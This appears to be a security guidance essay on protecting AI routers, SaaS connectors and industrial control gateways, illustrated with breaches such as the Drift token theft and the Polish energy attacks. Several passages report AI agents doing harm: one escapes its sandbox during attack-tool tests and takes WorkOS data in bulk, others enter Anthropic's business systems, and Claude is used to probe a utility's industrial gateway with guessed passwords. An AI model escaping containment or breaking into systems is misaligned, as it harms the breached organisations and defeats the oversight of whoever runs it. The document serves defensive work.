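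The final signature arrives only when the answer is complete, which is too late if the agent has already run a command from an earlier part. The user's software must either hold each tool call until it has a valid signature or require signatures partway through the answer, which Guan's design allows for unedited answers. It must also reject unsigned answers, because otherwise a router could bypass the check by removing the signature. Guan has built a prototype and tested it locally. Guan notes that a signature wouldn't prove which model weights the provider used or that the provider added no hidden prompt.

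As of September 2026, no major provider offered signatures that would let an agent verify a tool call before running it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic signs blocks of a model's reasoning, and Google signs reasoning and some tool calls, but these signatures are for the provider's own service to check when the user sends the material back, and by then the agent may have run the tool. OpenAI checks that tool calls have the right structure, and Bedrock keeps audit logs, but neither signs the calls.

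Ansari nevertheless rates tool-call signing as "currently deployable", because two of the four companies already have the basic technology. That seems a fair forecast of how quickly providers could act, but it doesn't help someone choosing a router today, because the user's software still has no signature it can verify.

Signing the answer also doesn't stop the router from stealing a password in the prompt, because the router reads the prompt before the provider receives it. Encrypting the prompt so that only the provider could read it would solve both problems, but like signing, it would need the provider's cooperation. Ansari found no documented service from Anthropic or OpenAI that runs models inside enclaves, so even with AEGIS, the user has to trust the provider with the text.

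### Choosing a connection

| Connection | Who can read the text | Can a router change a tool call unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct to the provider | The provider | There is no router |
| The company's own gateway | The provider, the gateway's administrators and anyone who breaks in | Only if an administrator or intruder does it |
| Someone else's ordinary router | The provider and every router in the chain | Yes |
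| Ordinary router with provider signatures, not yet available | The provider and every router in the chain | No, if signatures cover the request and the agent checks them before acting |
| Attested router, checked before sending | The provider | No, if the hardware and the reviewed code are sound |

A developer who uses one or two providers should connect to them directly. Managing separate accounts and bills is a nuisance, but this is the easiest way to avoid having to trust a router's operator.

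A company that needs shared budgets, central keys or rules on tool calls should host its own gateway, provided someone can patch it within a day. LiteLLM's record shows what can happen without prompt patching. The invented company with 800 users clearly fits this description. It can also use its egress allowlist to block employees' agents from contacting unknown routers, so that nobody can switch to one by changing a setting.

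If neither option is practical, an attested router is the next choice. The user's software must refuse to send anything until the attestation passes, and someone the user trusts must have reviewed the exact version that is running. An operator's statement that it uses secure hardware is not enough. AEGIS is a research prototype, so a company would have to find a product that does the same checks or build one.

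The remaining options are ordinary routers run by other people. A contract with a known company, in a country where the user could enforce it, doesn't prevent an attack, but it gives the operator a reason to behave and may be enough for moderately sensitive work. Good marketplace reviews are no substitute for such a contract, which should name every other company that handles the traffic.

Users should send an unknown router only text they would be willing to publish. Any agent that uses the router should run in a disposable sandbox that contains no credentials, with a person approving each command and reviewing the resulting code before anyone uses it. Anyone who has already used such a router for real work should replace every credential that passed through it and check what the agent installed or changed, even if nothing seems wrong.

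## Restricting SaaS connectors

A SaaS connector can fetch data at any time, whereas an untrusted router handles only the traffic that users send through it. The connector uses tokens that its vendor usually stores on the vendor's own servers. The customer can't patch or monitor those servers, so it has to limit what a thief could do with the tokens. Several customers affected by the August 2025 theft of tokens from Salesloft's Drift published accounts that show how much those limits matter.

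### The Drift compromise

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites so that visitors can contact the sales team. These companies could connect it to Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support tickets, and to other services such as Google Workspace. Drift held an OAuth token for each connection.

Attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account as early as March 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*. They later got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and obtained customers' tokens. When CyberScoop published the article, Salesloft had not explained how the attackers entered either system, so outsiders couldn't tell which of its controls had failed.

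From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to query customers' Salesforce records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attackers counted the accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, then exported large volumes of data. They searched the stolen data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data warehouse. Larsen and colleagues at Google believe the attackers mainly wanted these credentials.

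The attackers also had tokens for Drift's email integration. On 9 August they used some of them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. At each company, they could reach only the accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift.

In its first notice, on 26 August, Google repeated Salesloft's view that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Two days later Google told all Drift customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen. A customer who relied on the first notice might have left other tokens active.

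CyberScoop reports that the attackers targeted more than 700 customers. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) says the applications of more than 700 organisations were compromised. That is too strong if the count includes Okta, because the attackers failed to get into its records. Nearly 40 companies had disclosed their involvement when CyberScoop published its article, and more than 20 of them sold security products. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise* lists Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, SpyCloud and Tanium among the companies whose Salesforce data the attackers reached.

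### Cloudflare, Okta and Zscaler

Cloudflare (2025), which provides security and network services for websites, reports that an intruder first logged in with its stolen credential on 12 August at 22:14 UTC. Over the next four days the intruder listed the record types, studied how support staff handled cases and looked up Salesforce's request limits. On 17 August they exported the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

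The intruder didn't get any attachments, but some customers had pasted keys into the text of their cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in that text, saw no suspicious use of them, and replaced them all. Salesforce and Salesloft first notified Cloudflare on 23 August, six days after the export.

Okta, which sells login software, also used Drift, and the attackers tried Okta's token too. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) credits one control with stopping them, a Salesforce setting that accepted connections only from listed IP addresses. David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, told CyberScoop that the attempts came in a short burst. He suspects that one script tried all the stolen tokens and that the attackers didn't persist where it failed.

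Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July for reasons unrelated to security. It planned to retire the Drift token by the end of August, after checking that nothing still depended on it, but the attackers used the token first. They took customers' contact details, licensing information and the text of some support cases. Zscaler revoked the token as soon as Salesforce alerted it, a week after the thefts had ended.

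Okta's account is good evidence that an address limit stops a thief who uses a stolen token from their own server, since Okta found the failed attempts in its logs. It is much weaker evidence that the limit would stop a more determined attacker, because the thieves had been inside Drift's own cloud environment, and queries sent from there might have come from an address on Okta's list. Okta is also only one company, and it sells products for controlling access. Cloudflare recommends address limits to others but doesn't say what limits it had.

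The choice of allowed addresses also matters. Cloudflare traced the logins from 12 to 16 August to an Amazon server and the last login to DigitalOcean, another hosting company. Drift also ran on Amazon's cloud. A customer that allowed every Amazon address, instead of only those Drift used, would have admitted the intruder for all the preparatory work and blocked only the final export, which the intruder could then have run from the Amazon server.

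### Gainsight and the cases of 2026

The same method worked again within months. From late October 2025, attackers compromised Gainsight, which makes customer-management software, and used its tokens to enter customers' Salesforce systems. According to Okta, the tokens of more than 200 organisations were at risk. Okta, also a Gainsight customer, again reports that its controls kept the attackers out. Before the attacks, both Drift and Gainsight had published the IP addresses they connected from, and Salesforce could restrict access to those addresses. Other customers could therefore have applied the same restriction, if they had been willing to do the work.

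An address limit does little when the attacker works through the vendor's own system. In July 2026 an attacker exploited an unknown flaw in the analytics service Metabase Cloud to query some data belonging to one of its customers, Cypress, which makes software-testing tools. Any queries that Metabase passed to Cypress's databases would have come from the expected address. In June 2025 Asana, which makes project-management software, took its MCP server offline after finding a bug that could have exposed one customer's data to users at another. Those users would have been legitimate callers with their own valid tokens, so only Asana could fix the bug. Its customers could only have limited how much data the server could read.

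Connectors that a company builds for itself can also be dangerous. WorkOS had an internal tool that combined customer records, support discussions and Slack conversations for its sales staff. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* explains that the tool's interface was mistakenly open to the internet, accepted a weak credential meant for local development, and did not limit the rate of requests. An outsider first got in on 25 October and took records in bulk on 30 October. WorkOS noticed only after the bulk retrieval had ended, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of one of the connected systems.

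The outsider was an AI agent. WorkOS's first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident*, reported only that someone had used an AI-assisted attack framework. A security researcher then came forward and explained that an agent had escaped its sandbox during tests with ARTEX, the automated attack tool also used against LiteLLM gateways. An independent forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs. The researcher also told WorkOS that they had deleted the data and had not shared it, but this is harder to verify.

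The facts are less settled for Cathedral, a security startup whose AI agents entered Anthropic's business systems in October 2026. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports from Cathedral's draft findings that the agents got in through third-party software for sales, human resources and IT, and reached data including salary information, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

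Anthropic confirms that Cathedral accessed a limited set of these systems and data that included business contact details and some basic account records. It denies that Cathedral reached users' conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic says its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. It cut off access the same day. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral had earlier spent several days trying and failing to break into its software directly. The 12 hours may therefore cover only the successful attempt.

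Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of overstating the danger and breaking the rules of its testing programme by not disclosing all its activity. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Cathedral has a commercial reason to make the result sound serious, and Anthropic has one to make it sound minor. Neither has named the software or the flaws, so the public accounts don't show whether narrower tokens or an address limit would have helped.

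### Approving a connector and giving it an account

An operator can start by requiring an administrator to approve any new application before an employee connects it to company data. The large cloud services generally have a setting for this. The administrator should give more weight to what the connector could reach if its vendor were compromised than to the vendor's security questionnaire. Zscaler's chief information security officer, Sam Curry, told CyberScoop that Salesloft had passed Zscaler's questionnaire and probably hundreds of others.

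Questions are more useful when the customer can check the answers. Examples are whether the vendor publishes the addresses it connects from, whether its product can use tokens bound to a private key, where it stores tokens, and which other vendors can reach them. Workday, another Drift customer, disconnected the application and then had to investigate which of its own vendors used Drift.

Some vendors let customers keep the credentials. Airbyte copies data between cloud services and databases. In November 2026, an attacker broke into its cloud service through a poorly protected MCP server and a connector-building tool that could reach the internal network. Tricot (2026), in *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident*, reports that the attacker read, or may have read, the stored credentials of about 20% of Airbyte's cloud customers. Customers of Airbyte's hybrid product run the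 systems that move their data on their own infrastructure, and the attacker didn't reach those systems.

Running the software locally also has risks. The same attacker later published tampered copies of Airbyte's platform and nine of its connectors, which for a few hours could send credentials to an outside server. Customers who run connectors themselves need an egress allowlist and pinned versions, as an AI gateway does.

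After approving a connector, the administrator's next step is to cut its scopes. A website chatbot may need to create a record for each new sales enquiry and look up which salesperson should receive it, but it probably doesn't need to read years of support cases. At the invented company with 800 users, a chatbot with access to every ticket could have read the production database password that an engineer had pasted into one of them.

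Scopes are often too coarse to express this. A platform may offer a single scope for its API, which gives the connector access to everything the connecting account can see. If the administrator who installed the chatbot connected it through their own account, the chatbot's vendor may hold a token with an administrator's access. Cloudflare advises against using administrator accounts for vendors.

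Each connector should therefore have its own integration account, which can open only the records and fields it needs. If five connectors shared one account, each vendor would have the combined permissions of all five. The account's address list would also have to include all five vendors' servers, and an investigator might struggle to tell whose token a thief had used. Separate accounts also let the company turn off one connector without affecting the others.

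### Limiting source addresses

Restricting a connector by source address requires its vendor to publish a short, stable list of addresses, the platform to check calls against that list, and the customer to enter the list and keep it current. Okta notes that programs are easier to restrict this way than people, because programs usually connect from a fairly fixed range of addresses.

Companies need to restrict staff logins as well as connectors, because a thief with an employee's password may log in directly to the cloud service and bypass the company's login system. Okta sends its staff's traffic through a company VPN with its own private addresses, and Salesforce accepts staff logins only from those addresses.

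The safest first step is to record violations without blocking them. Over a month, the operator can compare the addresses a connector uses with those its vendor publishes, and ask about any differences. Cequence (2025), which sells API security, acknowledges that changing address ranges make allowlists hard to maintain, and recommends watching for tokens used outside the published ranges. Such an alert could have given Cloudflare more than four days' warning before the export, provided the allowlist left out Amazon addresses that Drift didn't use.

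Many customers can set an address limit today. Binding the token to a private key would be stronger, but both the vendor and the platform have to support it.

### Export caps, pasted secrets and unused grants

An export cap limits how many records a connector can read in a given time. Suppose a company has 150,000 support tickets, and a connector reads 400 of them on its busiest day. With a cap of 1,000 a day, a thief would need 150 days to copy them all. In five days they would get 5,000 tickets, or about 3%.

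The cap has to count records, because one bulk request can return thousands of them. If a connector never needs the platform's bulk-export feature, the operator should remove the connector's permission to use it. A patient attacker can work within any cap, and the one who breached Cloudflare looked up Salesforce's limits before starting. An attacker could also search for tickets that contain the word "password" and use the daily allowance to retrieve those.

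For that reason, the company should remove secrets from tickets and notes before anyone steals them. Larsen and colleagues recommend scanning with tools such as TruffleHog, an open-source program that finds keys and passwords in text. According to Cloudflare, the attackers also used TruffleHog. Cloudflare wrote its own scanner to look for known key formats and for strings too random to be ordinary words. It was searching mainly for its own tokens, whose format it knows. A customer's password for another system is much harder to find because it looks like any other word.

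The owner of a secret found this way should revoke it and remove it from the ticket. A support form can also warn customers when they are about to submit something that looks like a key, and offer a separate upload that deletes itself after a few days. Connectors shouldn't have access to those uploads.

Unused grants are easier to deal with. Zscaler could have disabled the token in July and restored access if anyone complained, though its wish to avoid breaking something was reasonable. A sensible rule is to suspend any grant unused for 30 days and delete it after 90, with exceptions for annual jobs. The review should cover accounts as well as tokens. The Cloud Security Alliance describes an extra user account that the Drift attackers created, apparently so they could return after losing their tokens.

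Regularly replacing grants that are still in use shortens the time a stolen copy works. Cloudflare now replaces its integration secrets weekly. The intruder who breached it took about four and a half days from first login to export, so a weekly replacement on a randomly chosen day would have had roughly a 65% chance of falling in that period. The chance would be higher if the intruder had stolen the token some time before using it. But an attacker who is still inside the vendor's systems can steal the replacement too.

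The table divides the work among those who have to do it.

| Step | Customer | Connector's vendor | Platform that holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Reviews each new connector | Explains every permission it requests | Lets administrators block unapproved connectors |
| Narrow scopes | Refuses unneeded access | Requests less, and works without optional access | Defines sufficiently narrow scopes |
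| Separate account | Creates it and sets its permissions | Accepts an account without administrator rights | Offers permissions by record type and field |
| Source-address limit | Enters and updates the list | Publishes stable addresses that it doesn't share | Enforces the list on every call |
| Export cap | Chooses the number | Spreads out its reading | Counts records for each connector |
| Removal of secrets | Scans text and revokes what it finds | Deletes copies it no longer needs | Supports scanning and redaction |
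| Expiry of grants | Suspends unused ones | Deletes tokens when a customer leaves | Shows when each grant was last used |
| Tokens bound to a key | Asks for them when buying | Protects the key and signs requests | Rejects tokens sent without proof |

### Connectors that index mail and files

An AI assistant that answers questions from a company's mail and documents is harder to restrict than a chatbot or calendar tool, because narrowing its scopes makes it less useful. Broader scopes also increase the damage from a stolen token. Drift's email integration exposed only the mailboxes that someone had connected to it, but an indexing connector often has a single grant for the whole organisation, and a thief with that token could read every mailbox it covers.

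Many of these connectors copy the text into an index so that the assistant can search it quickly. Building the index requires reading everything once, which looks much like data theft in the logs and would exceed any sensible export cap. The operator can raise the cap for a scheduled period during the first copy, then lower it to cover only new and changed documents.

Revoking the token later won't remove the index. If the vendor stores the index, the customer depends on the vendor to delete it, so the contract should require deletion by a deadline. A thief who breaks into the vendor may not need the token. Because the WorkOS tool collected text in one place, a single weak credential gave access to material from several systems, including summaries and excerpts of private conversations.

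The index also has to apply each document's access rules. If a manager removes an employee's access to a folder of salary reviews at noon, but the connector doesn't update its copy of the permissions until midnight, the assistant may quote the reviews to that employee for another 12 hours. An operator can measure this delay by putting an invented phrase in a document, removing a test user's access, and asking the assistant about the phrase from that user's account every few minutes until the assistant no longer finds it.

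Good search also makes old mistakes easier to exploit. An employee, or someone using their account, can ask for the production password and get the ticket that contains it without knowing the ticket exists. The company should scan for secrets before it builds the index.

The assistant, unlike a tool that copies phone numbers between systems, is also vulnerable to prompt injection in outside email, as in EchoLeak. The company therefore needs to limit where the assistant's answers can send data, even if it has protected its tokens well.

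Where speed allows, the assistant can search each service live with the permissions of the employee who asked. Each service then applies its current access rules, and the vendor doesn't need to keep a complete copy of the data. Live search tends to be slower and can miss documents that an index would find. A reasonable compromise is to index material that every employee may read, such as policies and product manuals, and to search mail and restricted folders live. Each source should have its own grant, so the company can disconnect mail without also disconnecting the manuals.

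### What the restrictions cost

Bradbury said Okta's address limits took days and weeks of testing and investigation, when setting them up should take a few clicks. Many cloud services don't offer such limits at all. Some vendors send traffic from addresses they share with other customers of the same cloud provider, so any of those customers could pass the check. When a vendor moves its servers without notice, the connector stops working until someone updates the list of allowed addresses. The customer should ask the vendor for advance notice of changes and name a person to receive it.

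Disconnecting a vendor means losing whatever its connector did. Mintlify, which hosts software documentation, ended its integrations with Composio, a service that connects AI agents to other applications, after Composio had a security incident in May 2026. When Mintlify reported on the incident, it was still looking for a safe way to restore the feature. Tricot reports that Airbyte restored most data transfers within three days of shutting down its cloud service, but some OAuth connectors were still unavailable in early December. A company should know in advance which work would stop without each connector and how staff could do it by hand.

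If employees wait three weeks for a connector to be approved, some will export the records to a spreadsheet and upload it to the new tool themselves. The administrator then has no token to revoke and no log of what the tool reads. An administrator could approve low-risk connectors, such as those that read only an employee's own calendar, within a day and save the longer review for those that reach customer records, mail, files or source code.

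When a platform doesn't offer a narrow enough scope, the company can copy the few fields a connector needs into a separate database each night and give the connector access only to that database. The data will be up to a day old, and someone has to maintain the copy. This is worth the trouble for a reporting tool that needs order totals but would otherwise be able to read every support case. If a connector needs live access to the full record, the company has to decide whether the connector's function justifies the exposure, which it usually doesn't for a chatbot that collects sales enquiries.

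## Restricting gateways into industrial control systems

A company may give a SaaS connector a nightly copy of a few fields when the platform offers nothing better, but in a plant, working from a copy should be the normal arrangement. The OT gateway sends readings to a place where office and cloud systems can use them, and those systems get no route back to the machines. Exceptions are harder to decide, such as when an engineer has to repair a controller from home or an AI system proposes a new temperature.

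### What differs in a plant

A security control that wrongly locks an operator out of a pump may cause a flood, which is far worse than office staff losing an hour's work because they can't get into their mail. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the FBI and the US departments of War, Energy and State, therefore puts safety and continuous operation first. The agencies say applying office-style zero trust wholesale to a plant is neither reasonable nor feasible.

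Plant equipment often stays in service for decades, so unauthenticated protocols remain common, and an intruder can often do damage with the same commands operators use.

| Task | Common office practice | Practice in CISA's guide |
|---|---|---|
| Finding devices | Scan the network | Listen to existing traffic, because a scan may knock an old device offline |
| Installing updates | As soon as possible | In planned maintenance windows, but more often for gateways and remote-access systems |
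| Protecting messages | Encrypt everything | Sign messages inside the plant, and encrypt those entering or leaving it |
| Managing accounts | One directory for the company | A separate directory for the plant |
| Changing a security rule | Approval from the IT team | Engineering, safety and operational reviews, with a backup before and after |
| Containing an intruder | Disconnect the machine | Check with process engineers what disconnecting it would do |

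Availability is another reason to prefer signing. If a certificate expires on a signed but unencrypted link, the equipment can still read the messages and the plant can keep running.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published on 15 January 2026 (ASD's ACSC, 2026). The NCSC describes its eight principles as goals rather than minimum requirements. CISA wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from five other countries, and published it on 3 December 2025. This guidance is voluntary and deals mainly with machine learning, language models and AI agents.

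### Levels, zones and conduits

The Purdue Model sorts a plant's systems by how close they are to the physical process. The table applies the model to the tank whose temperature appears on a cloud dashboard, and it includes uses of AI from CISA's AI principles.

| Level | What it contains | In the tank example | Possible use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and moving parts | Thermometer and heater | Supplies data for models |
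| 1 | Local controllers | Controller that adjusts the heater | Small predictive models that spot anomalies |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Operator's screen | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of the site | Historian, a database of past readings | Maintenance forecasts and advice to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Dashboard and office systems | Language models and agents working on exported data |

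To decide which systems may communicate, engineers supplement the levels with the zones and conduits of IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial security. A zone is a group of systems with similar security needs, and a conduit is a controlled path between zones. The heater's controller and the operator's screen might form one zone and the historian another.

An OT gateway belongs in a conduit between the plant and the business network. It usually sits in a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a buffer network between levels 3 and 4. A language model or agent belongs on the business side of the DMZ. The NCSC warns that gateways are high-value targets because they connect many devices and can give an attacker a lasting foothold. Rules inside the plant should therefore restrict the gateway as well, for example by letting it reach the historian but no controller.

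Some suppliers now build AI into equipment that needs an internet connection to work, which can create an unplanned conduit. The agencies advise buyers to ask whether such a product can run without the connection and whether the operator can switch off the AI features.

### Sending data out

The first step is to copy the historian's data to a second historian in the DMZ. Office systems, including any AI system, then query the copy over an authenticated web connection, while the industrial protocols stay inside the plant. An intruder who takes over the AI system can read everything it is allowed to query but has no path to the heater.

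The copy of plant data in the DMZ still needs protection. CISA and its partners single out network diagrams, equipment inventories and control logic as data that stays useful to attackers for years. A maintenance model may use vibration readings but seldom needs the plant's wiring diagrams. Operators should also run the process from the plant's own screens, because an intruder in the DMZ could falsify the copy.

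Where outside systems only need to monitor the plant, a data diode gives stronger protection. The hardware physically limits data to one direction, so a firewall mistake can't open a return path. The sender gets no confirmation that a reading arrived, so its software has to number the messages for the receiver to notice gaps. A cheaper alternative combines a one-way protocol with firewall rules, but a wrong setting could remove the one-way restriction.

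A data diode doesn't check what passes through it. The NCSC advises against installing one in each direction and relying on software to make incoming data safe. That setup gives the plant a two-way link again and exposes the software to whatever arrives.

If a link has to carry replies, the plant should open the connection so that the firewall needs no open inbound port for outsiders to find. A cloud service can still send commands back over that connection, so the firewall also has to limit which destinations the plant can connect to, and a filter should accept only replies with the expected structure and values.

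### Letting engineers in

Suppliers often need to repair equipment remotely. The operator can route them all through a jump host, a hardened machine in the DMZ, instead of giving each one its own connection into the plant. The supplier's engineer logs in there with a second factor, and the jump host opens a separate connection to the one system that needs work. The jump host records the session, and access ends when the maintenance window closes. CISA advises sending the recordings out of the plant network so that the log store doesn't become another way in.

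The NCSC's "browse down" principle requires a device used for administration to be at least as trustworthy as the system it manages. A family laptop does not meet this requirement, even if the engineer logs in correctly, because malware on it could issue commands during the session.

### A requested temperature change

The NCSC wants monitoring and analytics systems to have no direct control over plant equipment. CISA's AI principles are less strict, advising operators to limit active control by AI unless a person is involved, but they state that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Read-only access is therefore a sensible default, and an AI system that can access only the copy in the DMZ has it automatically.

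Suppose an AI system finds that the tank would use less energy at a different temperature. The safest arrangement is for it to recommend the change to an operator, who enters the new setpoint (the temperature the controller aims for) at the plant's own screen. This needs no inbound connection. If the plant wants the gateway to deliver proposals, the plant's supervisory system should hold each one until an operator accepts it, because an intruder in the gateway could otherwise approve their own request.

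In this invented example, the tank is at 70°C. The controller accepts setpoints from 60°C to 80°C and changes of at most 0.5°C a minute.

| Proposed change | Range check | Rate check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 74°C over 10 minutes | Pass | Pass, 0.4°C a minute | Goes ahead if the operator approves |
| To 95°C over 60 minutes | Fail | Pass, about 0.42°C a minute | Refused, even with approval |
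| To 78°C over 4 minutes | Pass | Fail, 2°C a minute | Refused, even with approval |

The controller makes both checks, so they still apply if an intruder controls the AI system, the gateway and the operator's screen. The intruder could then bring the tank to any temperature between 60°C and 80°C, but a swing across the whole range would take 40 minutes. Repeated swings might still ruin a batch, so the controller should also cap the number of changes per day.

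These limits protect the tank only if the gateway can't change them. The gateway should be able to send only new setpoints for this tank. A firewall that parses the industrial protocol can block commands that reprogram or stop the controller. Some newer controllers can also set read and write permissions for individual values.

Before approving a change, the operator can judge whether it makes sense today, which the limits can't do. That judgement requires evidence that didn't come from the AI. If an intruder has falsified a temperature reading, a harmful proposal may look reasonable, so the operator should check the reading against a second thermometer. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. They also warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the skill to run the equipment by hand.

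The last barrier is an independent safety system. The tank might have a cut-out with its own thermometer that switches off the heater at 90°C, with no connection to the gateway or the controller's network. If someone reprogrammed the controller, the cut-out would still prevent dangerous overheating, though the batch might be lost. CISA recommends separating safety systems from control systems, and its examples of past industrial malware include Trisis, which targeted a safety system. If an intruder reaches the safety network, shutting down the plant may be the right choice, because it limits the damage to lost production.

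### The attacks on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers sabotaged energy sites across Poland. Two reports by CERT Polska, a national computer emergency response team, describe the attacks.

| Site | Way in | Damage | What kept working |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Internet-facing firewall and VPN devices | Controllers for remote operation, communication devices, some operator computers and protection relays | Electricity generation |
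| Large heat and power plant serving nearly 500,000 customers | The same kind of device | Data on server disks | More than 100 computers where security software stopped the destruction of files |
| Smaller heat and power plant serving 50,000 residents | A controller with a cellular connection | Steam turbine and water treatment stopped for a short time | Heat and electricity for customers |

At every farm, the VPN was open to the internet and accepted a password without a second factor, according to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*. The attackers erased the devices afterwards, so investigators couldn't establish exactly how the attackers got in. Some devices had previously had serious unpatched flaws. Companies in the industry also commonly reuse passwords across sites, so one stolen password could have given access to several farms.

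Many farms had divided their networks into segments, but the attackers had administrator rights on the firewall that separated the segments, so they could give themselves access to all of them. A plant that relies on one device for its outer boundary and its internal divisions loses both when an attacker takes over that device.

The attackers then used default passwords to get into much of the equipment. They loaded corrupted software onto one make of controller, which made it restart endlessly. Some of these controllers could check the signature on new software, but nobody had turned the feature on, and a known flaw would have allowed attackers to bypass it. Where an operator's computer had a different administrator password, the attackers failed to guess it, and the computer was not damaged.

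The farms kept generating electricity because the damaged controllers handled communication with the grid operator. The operator could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely. CERT Polska believes the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation too, although losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

The large plant had jump hosts, but the attackers reached them through a VPN portal that required no second factor for the accounts they used. Some users' saved shortcuts also contained the login details for the jump hosts. The attackers also ran a program on a computer inside the network that connected out to their own server, and they sent traffic in through that connection. An egress allowlist could have stopped this, but a rule against inbound connections would not have.

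CERT Polska (2026) disclosed the attack on the smaller plant in August, after an investigation of more than three months. The plant had initially blamed maintenance contractors for the stoppage. The *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attackers' route back to a wind farm. They went from the farm's firewall to a cellular router that connected the farm to a private mobile network run by the grid operator. On that network they found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password, and used it to enter the plant's control network.

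The grid operator had required a serial link between the router and the farm's equipment, which was a sensible way to limit traffic between them. The farm complied, but the requirement didn't cover the router's management interface, which was reachable from the compromised firewall. The private network also let any device contact any other. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used such a route, but found that this configuration is common in Poland and believes it is widespread elsewhere.

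A data diode on the plant's link to its offices would not have stopped the attackers, because they came in through a different connection. An operator therefore has to find every modem, radio link and supplier's router before deciding where the boundary is. CERT Polska advises blocking traffic between devices on a private mobile network. An operator that can't verify the security of such a network should trust it no more than the internet.

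Once inside, the attackers switched the plant's controllers to stop mode and set passwords that locked the operators out. Limits on setpoints would not have prevented this, because stopping a controller doesn't require changing a setpoint. The operators recovered by resetting the controllers and restoring their programs from backups. This shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs. The attackers were still in the network when the recovery began.

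Investigators disagree about which group was responsible, though either could have got in through the same weaknesses. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska attributes the attacks to a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attribute them with moderate confidence to a different group.

### AI as the attacker's tool

There appears to be no public report yet of an attacker compromising an OT gateway connected to an AI system. Such a case could have gone unnoticed or unreported, and few plants may have connected AI this way so far. The Polish attacks show what can happen once someone controls a gateway, but not how often prompt injection or a faulty model would lead to such control.

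In the nearest known case, attackers broke into a water utility's office network in January 2026 and used Claude to survey it. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that Claude picked out a server running an industrial gateway. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Claude did this without being given any background on industrial systems, then studied the supplier's documentation and tried a list of likely passwords. The attempt to get into the plant's systems failed.

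Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports on later tests in which the consultancy Booz Allen gave AI models eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory. The models met every objective and moved physical equipment. In one case, they went from a compromised perimeter to the control network in just over 16 minutes. These results are a good reason not to count on obscure equipment to slow an intruder, although a laboratory may be easier to attack than a working plant with staff watching it.

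Attackers are also using AI to prepare for attacks on real plants. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) describes a US government warning of 19 August about AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens controllers. The attackers disguised the scripts as monitoring tools and searched for controllers exposed to the internet. Such a search won't find controllers that can't be reached from the internet.

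### Delay, emergencies and old equipment

The design keeps security checks out of the control loop, which avoids most of the delays that engineers reasonably worry about in processes that depend on precise timing. The tank's controller reads its thermometer and adjusts the heater without going through the gateway, and only a new setpoint has to wait for approval. A ten-minute wait hardly matters for a change that saves energy. If a process needs a response within a second, ordinary automation in the controller should provide it, because neither a remote AI system nor a person can be relied on to act in time.

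CISA and its partners recommend a fallback to conventional automation or manual control in case the AI system or its connection fails. The operator should test the fallback by disconnecting the gateway during planned maintenance and checking that the plant keeps running.

Being locked out in an emergency is a more serious danger. An operator facing a pressure alarm can't wait to find a lost phone or for a failed login server to recover. CISA therefore treats emergency access as essential and suggests "break-glass" accounts, which bypass the normal checks, exist for a limited time and leave a detailed record. The NCSC wants any attempt to use one to trigger the security team's most urgent alarm. Limiting these accounts to people at the plant, where possible, would keep them from becoming an easy route for remote attackers.

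Everyday access must also be quick, or someone may install an unapproved modem. Attackers can also lock the operator out, as they did at the smaller Polish plant, so the operator needs offline backups of every controller's program and a licensed copy of the software that loads them.

Old equipment often can't check a signature or support individual accounts. A modern gateway in front of it can authenticate callers and encrypt traffic on the exposed part of the route. The network behind that gateway is an implicit trust zone, so it should contain only the old equipment. The NCSC treats obsolete products as untrusted and advises against using them to enforce security. It regards segmentation as a temporary measure while the operator plans a replacement.

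Replacing controllers may take years and require a shutdown, but a small operator can do much of the most useful work sooner. It can take management interfaces off the internet, require a second factor for remote access and update the boundary devices. It should then change default passwords, starting with the equipment the boundary devices can reach. An operator who wants to connect AI to the plant should finish this work first, and then give the AI a copy of the readings.

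## Detecting a compromised intermediary and cutting it off

An operator who has restricted credentials, segmented the network and kept AI systems away from the plant's controls still has to plan for a successful break-in. A compromised intermediary is hard to detect because it uses valid credentials, belongs to a company-approved application, and calls its usual services.

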